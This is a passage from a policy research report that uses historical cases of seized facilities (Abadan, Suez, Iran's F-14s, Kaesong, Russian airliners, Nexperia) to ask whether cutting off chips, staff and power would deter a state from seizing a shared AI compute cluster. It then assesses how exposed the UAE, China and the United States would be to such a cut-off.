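Egypt was in a much better position than Iran to keep its customers. An oil company could replace Iranian oil with oil from Kuwait, but a shipowner who avoided Suez had to send the ship around Africa. According to *Suez Crisis (1956–1957)*, President Gamal Abdel Nasser also avoided an early fight over money by choosing not to press the question of who should receive the canal's fees.

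Egypt had also recognized its weakness and started recruiting pilots before the walkout. A host planning to seize a cluster could likewise recruit engineers in advance. It would have fewer candidates, however, because few countries have people who have run 100,000 accelerators, while many have ships' pilots.

### How long can aircraft fly without their makers' support?

Aircraft are a closer comparison for chips because they need specialised parts from a foreign manufacturer. Before its 1979 revolution, Iran bought 79 F-14 fighters from the United States and was the jet's only foreign customer. The new government inherited the jets but soon lost the American technicians and the legal supply of parts.

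An Iranian officer quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Persian Cats* said that many Iranian technicians left with the Americans, and that departing American technicians sabotaged 16 of the F-14s' long-range Phoenix missiles. The rest were safe in underground bunkers, although news reports at the time implied that the technicians had disabled all of them. Iran later repaired the 16 damaged missiles with parts stolen from the US Navy.

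When Iraq invaded in 1980, Iran quickly got the F-14s working. Farzin Nadimi, an analyst interviewed by Michigan Public (2026), says the air force brought back American-trained pilots, including some the new regime had purged, to teach others. Iran had large stocks of spare parts but used them up very quickly.

Counts of the surviving jets vary in what they measure:

| Year | Number of F-14s | What the number means |
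|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 79 | Aircraft delivered |
| 1985 | 25 | Aircraft in one fly-past over Tehran |
| 1988 | 68 | Aircraft that survived the war |
| 2015 | About 30, at least 12 flyable | Aircraft remaining |
| 2019 | About 24 | Aircraft in operation |

The figures for 1985 and 2015 come from StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2015), and those for 1988 and 2019 from The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019). The Space Review gives heavier wartime losses of 16 aircraft, including seven lost in accidents, which would leave 63.

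Iran's working jets fell from 79 to 24 in 40 years, an average loss of 3% a year, which is a little below the middle attrition rate for chips. But the decline was probably much faster at first. If the 25 jets in the fly-past were the only ones that could fly, Iran had lost the use of about 17% of its working jets each year since 1979. That is an upper limit, because Iran was at war and is unlikely to have sent every working jet to the fly-past.

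Some losses were also reversible. StrategyPage reports that Iran returned one F-14 to service after 14 years on the ground. A host could likewise store broken servers until it found the parts to fix them.

Russia is a larger and more recent example. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned exports of aircraft, parts, maintenance and technical documents to Russia. Foreign leasing companies asked for more than 500 jets back, worth well over $10 billion, according to DW's *Sanctions*. In March, President Vladimir Putin signed a law that let Russian airlines register the jets in Russia. The Russian aviation expert Vadim Lukashevich said this "effectively meant we have stolen the planes".

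Outsiders expected the cut-off to ground Russia's Western-made fleet within months, according to BlackSeaNews' *Russia's Circumvention of Sanctions to Sustain Civil Aviation in 2025*. A year later, Russian airlines were still flying 467 Airbus and Boeing jets, down from 544 before the cut-off (Philip 2023, *Russian airlines continue operating Western-made fleet by moving components from old aircrafts*). That 14% fall is faster than the high attrition rate for chips. Some of the 77 jets no longer flying may not have broken down, since airlines also ground aircraft when they have fewer passengers or routes.

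Russian airlines kept flying by taking parts from other aircraft (cannibalisation) and buying parts through third countries. Oliver Wyman's *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia’s Commercial Aviation* dates the first reports of cannibalisation to July 2022 and says the Russian regulator officially allowed it at the end of that year. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) says it had probably involved 25–30% of the fleet by September 2023, but that precise data do not exist.

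Russian aviation safety seems to have suffered under sanctions. Foreign-made planes had never accounted for more than 40% of the country's aviation incidents, but Novaya Gazeta Europe puts their share at around 60% in the first eight months of 2023. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia’s airlines face growing crisis as sanctions strangle aircraft maintenance* reports 11 engine failures between 1 December 2024 and 20 January 2025, more than twice as many as in the previous two months. The engine failures are weaker evidence because such small numbers can double by chance.

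Four years after the sanctions began, passenger numbers were in many cases close to pre-war levels, according to JBizNews' *Russia’s Airlines Keep Flying as Shadow Parts Network Beats Sanctions*. But the fleet was shrinking. Russian Life's *Turbulence (and Cannibalization) for Russian Airlines* (2026) cites a Russian newspaper report that this reduced traffic in 2025. The head of Russia's aviation regulator expects about 109 foreign aircraft to leave service by 2030 because nobody can fully maintain them, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russia’s Aviation Industry Has No Replacement for Western Aircraft* (2026). That would be 13% of the 817 foreign-made planes Russia had in April 2022.

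Oliver Wyman forecast that Russia's whole airline fleet would be 25% smaller in 2033 than in January 2022. That is a loss of about 2.6% a year over 11 years. Even if the forecast proves too optimistic, the sanctions did not ground the fleet within months.

### What happened at Kaesong after the power went off?

The Kaesong industrial park in North Korea lost its electricity as well as its foreign managers. It opened in 2004, just across the border from South Korea. About 125 South Korean companies made consumer goods there with 53,000 North Korean workers and 800 South Koreans, according to Daily NK.

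On 10 February 2016, South Korea suspended operations at the Kaesong park in response to a North Korean nuclear test and rocket launch. The next day, the North expelled the remaining South Koreans, moved to confiscate the companies' assets and put the park under military control. The South shut off the power and water on 12 February, according to DW's *South Korea cuts power to Kaesong park* (2016).

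Production stopped at once. The first reports of a restart came in October 2017, when The Korea Times (2017) relayed a Radio Free Asia report that North Korea had been running 19 clothing factories for six months. The factories supposedly used electricity diverted from weapons plants and hid their lights behind curtains. If the report was right, they restarted around April 2017, about 14 months after the cut-off. But in November, the think tank CSIS examined satellite images and concluded that the park was not operational in any real sense, though a few curtained sewing rooms might have been hard to detect in such images.

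The evidence for later production is stronger. In April 2023, South Korean officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that at least 30 factories in the Kaesong Industrial Complex were probably running, judging by vehicle movements and estimates of how much electricity the North was sending there (*North increases operations in Kaesong Industrial Complex almost three-fold*). The South Korean government publicly put the number at about 10 that May and 30 in December, according to The Korea Times (2023).

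Thirty factories are about a quarter of the number of companies that had operated there. North Korea could therefore restore some production without South Korean power, but it took years. It also had to find new customers, and Radio Free Asia's sources said the clothes went to North Korea's own market and China.

By late 2024, the North no longer had any use for the South's power connection. Its soldiers began removing the wires in November but left the pylons standing, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea removing inter-Korean power lines in latest move to sever ties* (2024). Thermal images described in Daily NK's *Satellite thermal imaging confirms North Korea running South Korean factories without authorization* show heat from five South Korean facilities, including an auto-parts factory. Other parts of the park had decayed, and somebody had stripped the 15-storey support centre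 for parts.

Clothing factories need very little electricity compared with an AI cluster. North Korea could divert enough to run some sewing machines, but sparing a gigawatt for a cluster would have been far harder. Crimea's blackout also showed that a host can replace imported power only as fast as it can find a comparable supply.

### What happened when Nexperia split in two?

Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes simple components, such as transistors and diodes, that often cost only a few cents but are essential to carmakers. It relied on its European operations for silicon wafers, the discs on which chips are made, and on a plant in Dongguan, China, to turn them into finished chips.

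Braun's *State Intervention Paused* reports that on 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law, the Goods Availability Act, to intervene in Nexperia. A week later, a Dutch court suspended the company's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. China retaliated by halting exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, according to Technology Magazine's *How Nexperia’s Chip Rift Exposes Supply Chain Fragility*, and carmakers warned they might have to stop production.

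Nexperia's Dutch head office then stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, China, on 26 October, saying the local managers had failed to comply with agreed terms, according to Reuters' *Auto Chip Squeeze Worsens As Nexperia Cuts Wafers to China* (2025). Evertiq's *Nexperia navigates China challenges* (2025) reports the head office's estimate that the Chinese plants had enough stock to keep running for several months.

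Output in China seems to have fallen only slightly. World Trade Scanner's *Nexperia China in Netherlands Seeks New Wafer Suppliers* reports Wingtech's claim that the Chinese business had delivered more than 11 billion chips since mid-October and that production had dropped 14%. Wingtech had an incentive to reassure customers, and stocks of old wafers would have hidden some of the damage.

The Chinese side also found other suppliers. In December it told customers that it had enough Chinese wafers for all of 2026 (Techzine, *Nexperia live blog*). By April it was saying it could get all its wafers from Chinese suppliers by the second half of the year (van Gerven, 2026, *Nexperia China shifts to full local chip production amid geopolitical split*). If so, replacing the Dutch supply took less than a year.

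The Dutch side, in turn, had lost reliable access to the plants that finished its chips. It planned to expand capacity elsewhere in stages during 2026.

This looks a little like counter-seizure, because after the Netherlands took control of the company's head office, the Chinese managers broke away with the plants on Chinese soil. Nexperia (2025) announced that the Dutch minister had suspended the order on 19 November, 50 days after it was issued. The minister cited positive developments, and China and the United States had by then reached a diplomatic agreement that eased the dispute. The risk to carmakers probably added to the pressure, but nobody can say how much. The order was suspended, but the court's ruling stayed in force and the two halves of the company remained apart.

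It is unclear how much of this the Dutch government foresaw. Nexperia's managers must have known the company could not finish its chips without China, but ministers may not have expected Beijing to stop the exports.

China could replace the wafers because many companies can make wafers for simple chips. A host that lost its supply of advanced accelerators would have far fewer alternative suppliers.

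### Would Taiwan's chip plants stop working?

Mark Liu, then chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, made the best-known claim that a seized facility would be useless. He told CNN in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force", because an invasion would leave its factories inoperable.

Liu was talking about the plants' dependence on other countries as well as the refusal of TSMC's staff to help. Data Center Dynamics' *TSMC chairman on Chinese invasion of Taiwan* quotes him as saying that the plants need a "real-time connection" with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and software diagnosis. He also said an invasion would hurt China, which provided about 10% of TSMC's business, by suddenly cutting off its most advanced components (Taipei Times, 2022).

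Nobody has tested this claim, and Liu had an obvious interest in discouraging an invasion. The claim is still more plausible than a similar one about an AI cluster, because a chip plant uses up chemicals and other materials every day, while a cluster mainly needs electricity and cooling. Nexperia's plants in China kept working after a cut-off, but they do much simpler work than TSMC's.

Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, could also disable its machines in Taiwan remotely. ASML had reportedly reassured Dutch officials that it could. An invader might try to block the shutdown command by cutting the plant's outside connections, as a host could with a cluster. But the invader would then also lose the remote diagnosis that Liu described, and the machines would still need ASML's parts and servicing.

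### Which cases are most like a cluster?

The six actual cases differ widely in how fast output fell:

| Case | What outsiders withheld | What happened to output | What replaced it | Did the taker know beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abadan, 1951 | Staff, tankers and customers | Exports fell to zero in about four months | Very little until after the 1953 coup | Yes, but it expected to keep staff and customers |
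| Suez, 1956 | 93 pilots | A brief dip at most | Egyptian and foreign pilots, within days | Yes, and it recruited early |
| Iran's F-14s, 1979 | Parts and technicians | At least 25 of 79 jets could fly in 1985 | Stockpiled and stolen parts | Partly; it inherited the jets |
| Kaesong, 2016 | Power, water, managers and customers | Production stopped at once | The North's own power, for about a quarter of the factories by 2023 | Yes, but the shutdown came first |
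| Russia's airliners, 2022 | Parts, servicing and documents | 14% fewer jets flying after a year | Cannibalised and smuggled parts | Yes, but the sanctions came first |
| Nexperia's Chinese plants, 2025 | Wafers | A 14% drop, according to the owner | Chinese wafers, within about a year | Probably |

The aircraft are the best guide to how a seized cluster would wear out. Jets and accelerators are both complicated machines that the taker cannot build, but there are many of each type, so technicians can strip some to repair others. The taker can also use them without selling anything abroad. If a cluster of 100,000 accelerators declined as fast as Russia's Western jets did in their first year, it would still have about 86,000 working after a year, which is plenty for a six-month training run.

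A host could use failing chips more freely than an airline can use failing aircraft, because a GPU failure usually just interrupts a job, while an engine failure may kill people. But aircraft are designed for decades of repair, and many independent firms know how to service them. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks are much newer, and a host might find it harder to swap parts between them than an airline would between aircraft.

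A seized cluster would lose its lead long before it wore out. Aircraft are a poor guide to how quickly that would happen, because they can stay competitive for longer. The National Interest still ranked the F-14 among the world's most capable fighters in 2019, 13 years after the US Navy retired it.

Kaesong is the better comparison for a cluster that runs on imported electricity, because production there stopped as soon as the power did. Abadan is relevant to a host that hopes to rent out a cluster, because foreign customers could take their work to other data centres, much as oil companies turned to Kuwait. Suez is mainly evidence about staff, and it suggests that a prepared host could replace them faster than their former employer expects.

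### Do these cases show that dependence fails to deter?

These cases can't show how often dependence deters seizure, because in almost all of them somebody went ahead. Suppose 100 governments would each like to seize a foreign-owned plant, and 90 decide against it because they could not run it alone. Anyone who studied only the ten seizures would conclude that dependence never deters, although it had deterred 90 of the 100 governments.

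Abadan may have had this kind of hidden effect. Britain and the oil companies wanted to stop nationalisation from spreading to countries such as Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Kuwait. According to a CIA digest from November 1952, reproduced in Norouzi's *Iran's Status in the Cold War* (2025), other Western oil concessions in the region seemed secure for the moment. Those governments had just watched Iran lose all its oil exports, but they also had less reason to nationalise because they had been offered better terms. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq all signed agreements between 1950 and 1952 that gave them half of the profits, according to Jefroudi. And Abadan did not deter Nasser. *The Collapse Narrative* says Mossadegh's programme gave him a blueprint.

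The same problem affects the evidence on decay. A government is more likely to seize a facility if it thinks it can cope afterwards, as Egypt did, so the seized facilities may have held up better than an average one would. But governments can also go ahead because they have misjudged the risk, as Iran did at Abadan.

A threatened cut-off can deter a host from seizing a cluster only if the host would keep its supplies by leaving the cluster alone. Several of the cases therefore don't test deterrence. Iran's revolutionary government inherited its F-14s rather than seizing them. North Korea took the Kaesong park after South Korea had closed it, and Russia kept its leased jets after the West had banned the supply of parts. North Korea and Russia would have lost outside support whether or not they seized anything.

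A fair test would compare seizure rates at high and low levels of dependence across all the foreign-owned facilities that a host could have seized, including those it left alone. Even then, the comparison could mislead, because companies may avoid building easily run plants in countries they distrust. It is also hard to interpret the fact that China has not invaded Taiwan. Liu's argument would predict this, but the risk of a war with the United States could explain it just as well.

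## Which states could be cut off, and would that deter them?

A cut-off would hurt a Gulf state much more than it would hurt the United States. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) imports its AI chips, while China makes some of its own. American companies design most of the world's AI chips but rely on Taiwan and other allies to make them.

Ownership of AI chips is even more lopsided than production. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about 5 million H100s. Chinese companies had just over 5%, and their share was falling. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also counts chips by owner,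 while the earlier estimate of about 15% for China counts clusters by location.

### How exposed is each host?

Suppose each of these states seized a shared cluster of 100,000 accelerators and, at the high attrition rate, needed about 9,000 replacements a year.

The UAE could get replacements only from a stockpile, a smuggler or a friendly government. It might also run short of skilled workers. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 15% of the AI specialists in the UAE were educated there, compared with over 50% in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70% in the United States. Executives told Semafor in May 2026 that the country lacked expertise as well as chips, and that the conflict with Iran was discouraging skilled workers from coming. Many of the foreign specialists already there could leave after a seizure.

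China is much better placed to withstand a cutoff. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make about 6 million. Huawei's best chip does about a seventh as much work as Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's 2026 output has roughly a twenty-fifth of the computing power of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

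That gap would stop China from keeping up with the largest clusters but would do little to stop it from maintaining a seized one. Replacing the computing power of 9,000 B300s would take about 63,000 Huawei chips, or 4% of Huawei's 2026 output. The Huawei chips would not fit into Nvidia's servers, but China could install them alongside in separate servers.

China's main weakness is high-bandwidth memory. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company makes this memory in volume yet, and that Huawei sells chips with its own brand of memory without naming the manufacturer. A stricter ban on foreign memory could therefore reduce Huawei's output. However, the United States and its allies already refuse to sell China the best chipmaking machines, so they can no longer threaten to withhold them.

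Selling chips to China gives the United States a supply it can later cut off. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) ended the presumption that the United States would deny licenses to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Officials now consider each application separately. If Chinese companies come to rely on H200s, a threat to stop sales will be more effective than it was before.

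The United States could easily find 9,000 replacement chips, since Nvidia makes that many in about 13 hours, but Nvidia does not own the factories. TSMC does almost all advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, according to *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report by the Taiwanese news agency CNA. South Korea makes roughly two-thirds of the world's memory chips, and the Netherlands and Japan supply many of the most advanced chipmaking tools.

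TSMC is slowly building factories in Arizona. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first was increasing production in July 2026, after five years of construction. TSMC planned to start moving equipment into the second in late 2026 and into the third in September 2027. President Trump attended the ground-breaking for a further expansion on 5 December 2026. That day, SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026) relayed another New York Times report that American companies still depended heavily on Taiwan for advanced chips.

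| Host | Source of 9,000 replacements a year | What outsiders could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Stockpiles, smugglers or China | Nearly all new accelerators, foreign engineers, cloud software |
| China | About 4% of Huawei's output | H200s, foreign memory, servicing of chipmaking tools |
| United States | About 13 hours of Nvidia's output | Taiwanese manufacturing and packaging, Korean memory, Dutch and Japanese tools |

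### Could allies cut off the United States?

In theory, America's allies could severely damage its AI industry by cutting off its supply of new chips. Somala and Bye's figures imply that Nvidia's 2026 output has the computing power of about 19 million H100s, close to the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the whole world had at the end of 2025. If the allies stopped manufacturing for American companies, the United States would keep its installed chips but lose the growth in computing power that makes up most of its advantage.

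But the allies would have trouble using the factories without American help. Nvidia and Google own the most important chip designs, and American companies make some of the tools TSMC relies on. The allies also have few places to put the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major AI clusters in operation. Taiwan and South Korea would also risk losing their military protection and their best customers by punishing the seizure of a single cluster.

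The supplier countries would also need to act together. If only the Netherlands withheld its chipmaking tools, existing factories would keep producing chips for some time. Forethought's proposed joint project includes the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea among its founding members but leaves out Taiwan, the supplier whose refusal would hurt the United States soonest. The members would have to persuade Taiwan to take the greatest risk on their behalf without belonging to the project.

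The United States has little reason to fear that a shared cluster would stop working if seized. It might still hesitate to seize one, because it values its alliances and does not want its allies to build a rival supply chain.

### What has Washington agreed with the Gulf states?

In May 2025, the Trump administration announced a series of chip deals with Gulf states that show how this kind of dependence works. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* reports that the UAE would be able to buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, a state-backed Emirati company, and the rest to American companies running data centres in the UAE. A planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi could eventually hold 2.5 million chips. Saudi Arabia would get about 1 gigawatt of AI computing, starting with 18,000 chips.

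The article warned that each side could hurt the other. Washington could restrict or withdraw export licences. The Gulf states could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or "even try to seize control of the chips". They might do this if they thought Washington had broken its promises, or if AI became so important that they felt they had to control it. Sam Winter-Levy, who worked on *The Compute Coalition*, made the same point in Arab News' *Oil to algorithms*.

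The balance between these threats would change as the chips arrived. Suppose the UAE received 500,000 chips a year for five years, with 100,000 of them going to G42. If it seized the American-owned chips after one year, it would gain 400,000 and lose the 400,000 that G42 expected over the next four years. If it waited until three years had passed, it would gain 1.2 million and lose only 200,000. This count understates the loss, because later chips would be faster and the UAE would also lose rent and taxes from the American companies. Still, a fixed programme of deliveries deters less each year. Partners who want the threat to last need something more to offer when the programme ends.

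Deliveries were much slower than planned. In November 2025, Washington authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. By July 2026, only a first batch had reached G42, according to Just Security.

Washington then relaxed the rules for the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July, lets UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, import advanced AI chips without a licence. It also exempts G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the US government acts to keep it. If the two have not become American companies by then, they will have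 to apply again.

Just Security argues that the United States gave up valuable control over computing power and got little in return. Approved buyers no longer have to meet the security conditions in the old licences, including limits on remote access from China. The UAE seems to have made no new security commitments.

The rule change has mixed effects on deterring a seizure. It makes stockpiling easier, because even the defence ministry can now buy chips freely. But it also gives the UAE less reason to seize chips, since it can buy them, and more to lose if Washington takes that freedom away. Washington could do so quickly, because export-control rules are exempt from the usual requirement for public comment. This one took effect four days before its official publication.

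Saudi Arabia got no such exemption. In October 2026, Humain announced a programme with Nvidia to install about 27,000 GPUs in several phases, Hancock reports. If each phase needs approval, Washington can threaten to refuse the next one, which is a smaller and more believable threat than a complete break with Riyadh.

### How quickly would the chips have to fail?

The threat of losing future deliveries deters only a host that values them. A host that wants to complete one urgent project may not mind losing them, and cutting it off would then stop the project only if the seized cluster failed first.

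Take a project that needs 100,000 chips for 100 days. The work required is

100,000 × 100 ÷ 365 = 27,400 chip-years

where a chip-year is the work one chip does in a year. At the high attrition rate of 9% a year, the cluster would lose about 2.4% of its chips in 100 days. The host could make up the lost work by running the remaining chips for another 30 hours.

For decay alone to make the project impossible, all the work the cluster would ever do has to be less than 27,400 chip-years. A cluster that starts with N₀ chips and loses them at a rate r does N₀ ÷ r chip-years of work before the last chip fails. The project is therefore impossible only if

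r > 100,000 ÷ 27,400 = 3.65 per year

That means losing about 1% of the remaining chips every day, which is roughly 40 times the high attrition rate and would eliminate half the cluster in 69 days.

| Time until half the chips have failed | Time needed for 100 days of work |
|---|---|
| 7.7 years (9% a year) | 101 days |
| 1 year | 111 days |
| 6 months | 126 days |
| 3 months | 188 days |
| 69 days or less | The host never finishes |

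To stop a project that needs the whole cluster, half the chips have to fail within about 69% of the project's planned length, whatever the cluster's size. If the project needs only half the cluster for 100 days, the chips would have to fail twice as fast, with half gone in about 35 days.

One case from the earlier calculations meets the threshold. A host that lost 9% of its chips a year and abandoned a whole 72-chip rack after each failure would do only 56 days' worth of work before running out of chips. But a government with an urgent project would surely try to salvage some of those racks. Partners who want to stop a 100-day project need something that works faster than wear, such as control of the electricity or a one-month operating licence.

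A host that wants to rent out the cluster for years is much easier to deter, mainly because it would lose customers. American companies would probably leave at once, by choice or because Washington ordered them to. Other customers would want newer chips, which the host couldn't buy. If the largest clusters kept doubling in size every nine months, a cluster that started at the same size would have about 1% of their computing power after five years. Wear would matter less. At 9% attrition, the cluster would still do 81% of its full work over five years.

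The UAE currently looks more like this commercial host. Its AI minister has described a measured expansion that follows demand, and G42 is working on banking tools with Spain's Santander, according to Just Security. A government with these plans would give up a lot by seizing the chips. In a war, though, the same government might want 100 days of work from the cluster and care much less about whether it still ran in the fifth year.

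### Would suppliers carry out the threat?

Washington would be in a strong position to punish a Gulf host. It regulates the export of Nvidia's chips, and the cluster's owners would probably be American companies, so it would not need much help from its allies.

The United States could also act through the companies that run data centres. Richardson and colleagues point out that this control extends to chips that have already left the country, which export licences do not easily reach. They compared American and Chinese operators by investment value and found only American companies in 26 countries, only Chinese companies in eight, and both in five, including Saudi Arabia. The Saudi government could therefore ask Chinese companies already working there to take over from departing American ones.

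A Gulf government might still doubt that Washington would cut it off. In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a rule limiting chip exports to most of the world, just before it was due to take effect. It has since eased restrictions on China and the UAE. Just Security notes that Trump's family has financial ties to G42's royal owner through a cryptocurrency business. A host government could conclude that any cut-off would end in a deal after a few months.

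However, these decisions are weak evidence of how Washington would respond to a seizure. Washington relaxed the rules for the UAE to reward a friendly government. Western governments had sold Russia aircraft for decades, but they banned exports of parts within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine.

The cost to the suppliers could matter more than their past decisions. Half a million chips a year would be about 8% of Nvidia's 2026 output. Nvidia could sell these chips to someone else during a shortage, but would lose much of the revenue during a glut. The UAE also invests heavily in American companies, including AI companies, and could stop.

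CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* argues that cheap energy and light regulation are making the Gulf increasingly indispensable to the growth of AI. If so, Washington would be reluctant to lose access to it. But losing the Gulf would slow American companies without stopping them, because its advantage is small on other measures. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that before the war with Iran, a large data centre took about 22 months to start operating in the UAE and 24 in the United States. The six Gulf monarchies together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total.

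The Gulf states also have some influence over chipmaking. Qatar supplies over a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. South Korea gets about 70% of its crude oil from the Middle East. If the Gulf states retaliated together, they could make South Korea and Taiwan much less willing to support a cut-off. But the UAE doesn't control Qatar's helium, and Qatar would have little reason to give up exports to help the UAE keep a seized cluster.

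### Would China supply the host?

A host facing an American cut-off would probably turn to China first, but China could not replace the planned American deliveries. A Huawei chip has about a seventh of the performance of a B300, so matching 500,000 B300s would take 3.5 million Huawei chips a year, more than twice what Huawei makes. China's own companies want those chips too. The first planned use of Huawei's AI chips abroad, which Malaysia announced in May 2025, involved only 3,000.

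Keeping a seized cluster running would take far fewer resources. Sending the 63,000 Huawei chips needed to offset a year of wear would use about 4% of Huawei's output. Beijing could also send engineers, and Chinese workshops could repair the Nvidia chips. In return, Beijing might ask to use the cluster, and access to American chips that it cannot buy could well be worth 4% of Huawei's output.

The host would then depend on China instead of the United States. A government that seized the cluster to gain independence might dislike this but could tolerate it long enough to finish a project. The exchange looks worse for a commercial host, which would be giving up the world's best supplier for one about four years behind.

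### How might a host prepare for a cut-off?

The most obvious way for a state to prepare for a cutoff is to stockpile chips. At the high attrition rate, 45,000 spares would keep a 100,000-chip cluster at full size for five years. The UAE would import about that many chips in a month under the 2025 plan.

SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei, despite American export controls, had stockpiled over 2.9 million TSMC-made processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. The Decoder reports that this stock supported Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025, and that analysts expected it to run out within nine months. By then Huawei's main problem was a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. A stockpile helps only until the scarcest part runs out, but a host with complete servers in a warehouse would have every part it needed.

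Partners could limit hoarding by sending a new part only when the host returned a broken one. This would work for parts that fit only the shared cluster. It would do little in the UAE, where government agencies can import complete AI servers for other purposes and strip them for parts.

A host could also try to build its own industry. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) warns that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage other countries to create rival supply chains. China has put nearly $100 billion into chipmaking through its main state investment fund. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, analysts expect Chinese chips to take over most of China's AI accelerator market, which Nvidia once led.

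Few other hosts could build their own chip industry. Even TSMC needed about five years to get one factory in Arizona working. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how long a country would need to make its own AI chips as an open research question. A small host would probably need longer than the useful life of any cluster it might seize. The greater long-term danger is that China starts to export enough chips that a small host doesn't need its own industry.

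Some states may refuse to host a shared cluster on these terms. CNAS notes that even close allies are calling for computing that does not depend on American companies, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, is backing a data centre in Paris with the French company Mistral. As with operating licences, partners could make the terms more acceptable by agreeing in advance on when they may withhold supplies. But a host that buys American chips is exposed to American pressure with or without a shared project. Joining one might reduce that exposure if Washington needed other members' consent to withhold supplies.

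The most dangerous response is to hurry. A host that expected its cluster to decline would want to run its most valuable jobs immediately, and might skip safety tests to save time. It would be more likely to skip them if the cluster had less time left. If the chips were going to stop after 30 days, the host would have little reason to spend ten days checking whether a new model was safe.

Fear of a cut-off could also cause a seizure. A host that expects its partners to withdraw their engineers and stop deliveries will lose that support whether or not it seizes the cluster, so it may as well take the chips while they still work. Partners could reduce this danger by withholding supplies in stages and promising to restore them if the host returns the cluster. They could also keep the most powerful models' weights elsewhere, so that a host that seized the cluster in a hurry would have less to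 run on it.

### Could a cut-off work alongside other threats?

A cut-off works slowly, so it would be more useful combined with a faster response. Counter-seizure, in which the other partners take control of the shared chips they host, could partly fill that role. Suppose five partners each host 100,000 shared chips and one seizes its site. The other four can immediately take control of the remaining 400,000, giving them a lead of four to one. If they then expand 2.5-fold in a year while the host loses 9% of its chips, the lead grows to about eleven to one. Counter-seizure would protect the partners during the first 100 days, and the cut-off would stop the host from catching up afterwards.

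Economic sanctions would add a cost unrelated to the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value a 100-megawatt AI data centre in the United States at roughly $10 billion over its life. A cluster of 100,000 GB200s uses about twice that much power, so it might be worth $20 billion. According to the rule in the Federal Register, the UAE's investment in the United States is over $1 trillion. If a seizure carried a 2% chance of losing all of that, the expected loss would be about $20 billion, the same as the cluster's estimated value.

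Such a large threat is harder to believe, because freezing $1 trillion of investments would frighten other foreign investors. Smaller sanctions, such as barring the host's AI companies from American cloud services, would harm the United States less and be more proportionate to the offence. They would hurt a commercial host more than one with an urgent military project.

More threats would not necessarily make the partners safer. Barnett and Scher consider a world in which states hold back one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage, and they rate the risk of war in that world as high. Withholding parts and freezing assets are less likely than sabotage to start a war, and the partners can reverse both. It would make sense to use those measures first and to keep force out of the agreement.

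None of these measures would do much against the United States as host. Its national clusters would be larger than anything the other partners could seize, and sanctions would badly hurt those partners too. They could protect themselves better by placing fewer of the shared chips in the United States, though that would make the project less attractive to the US government.
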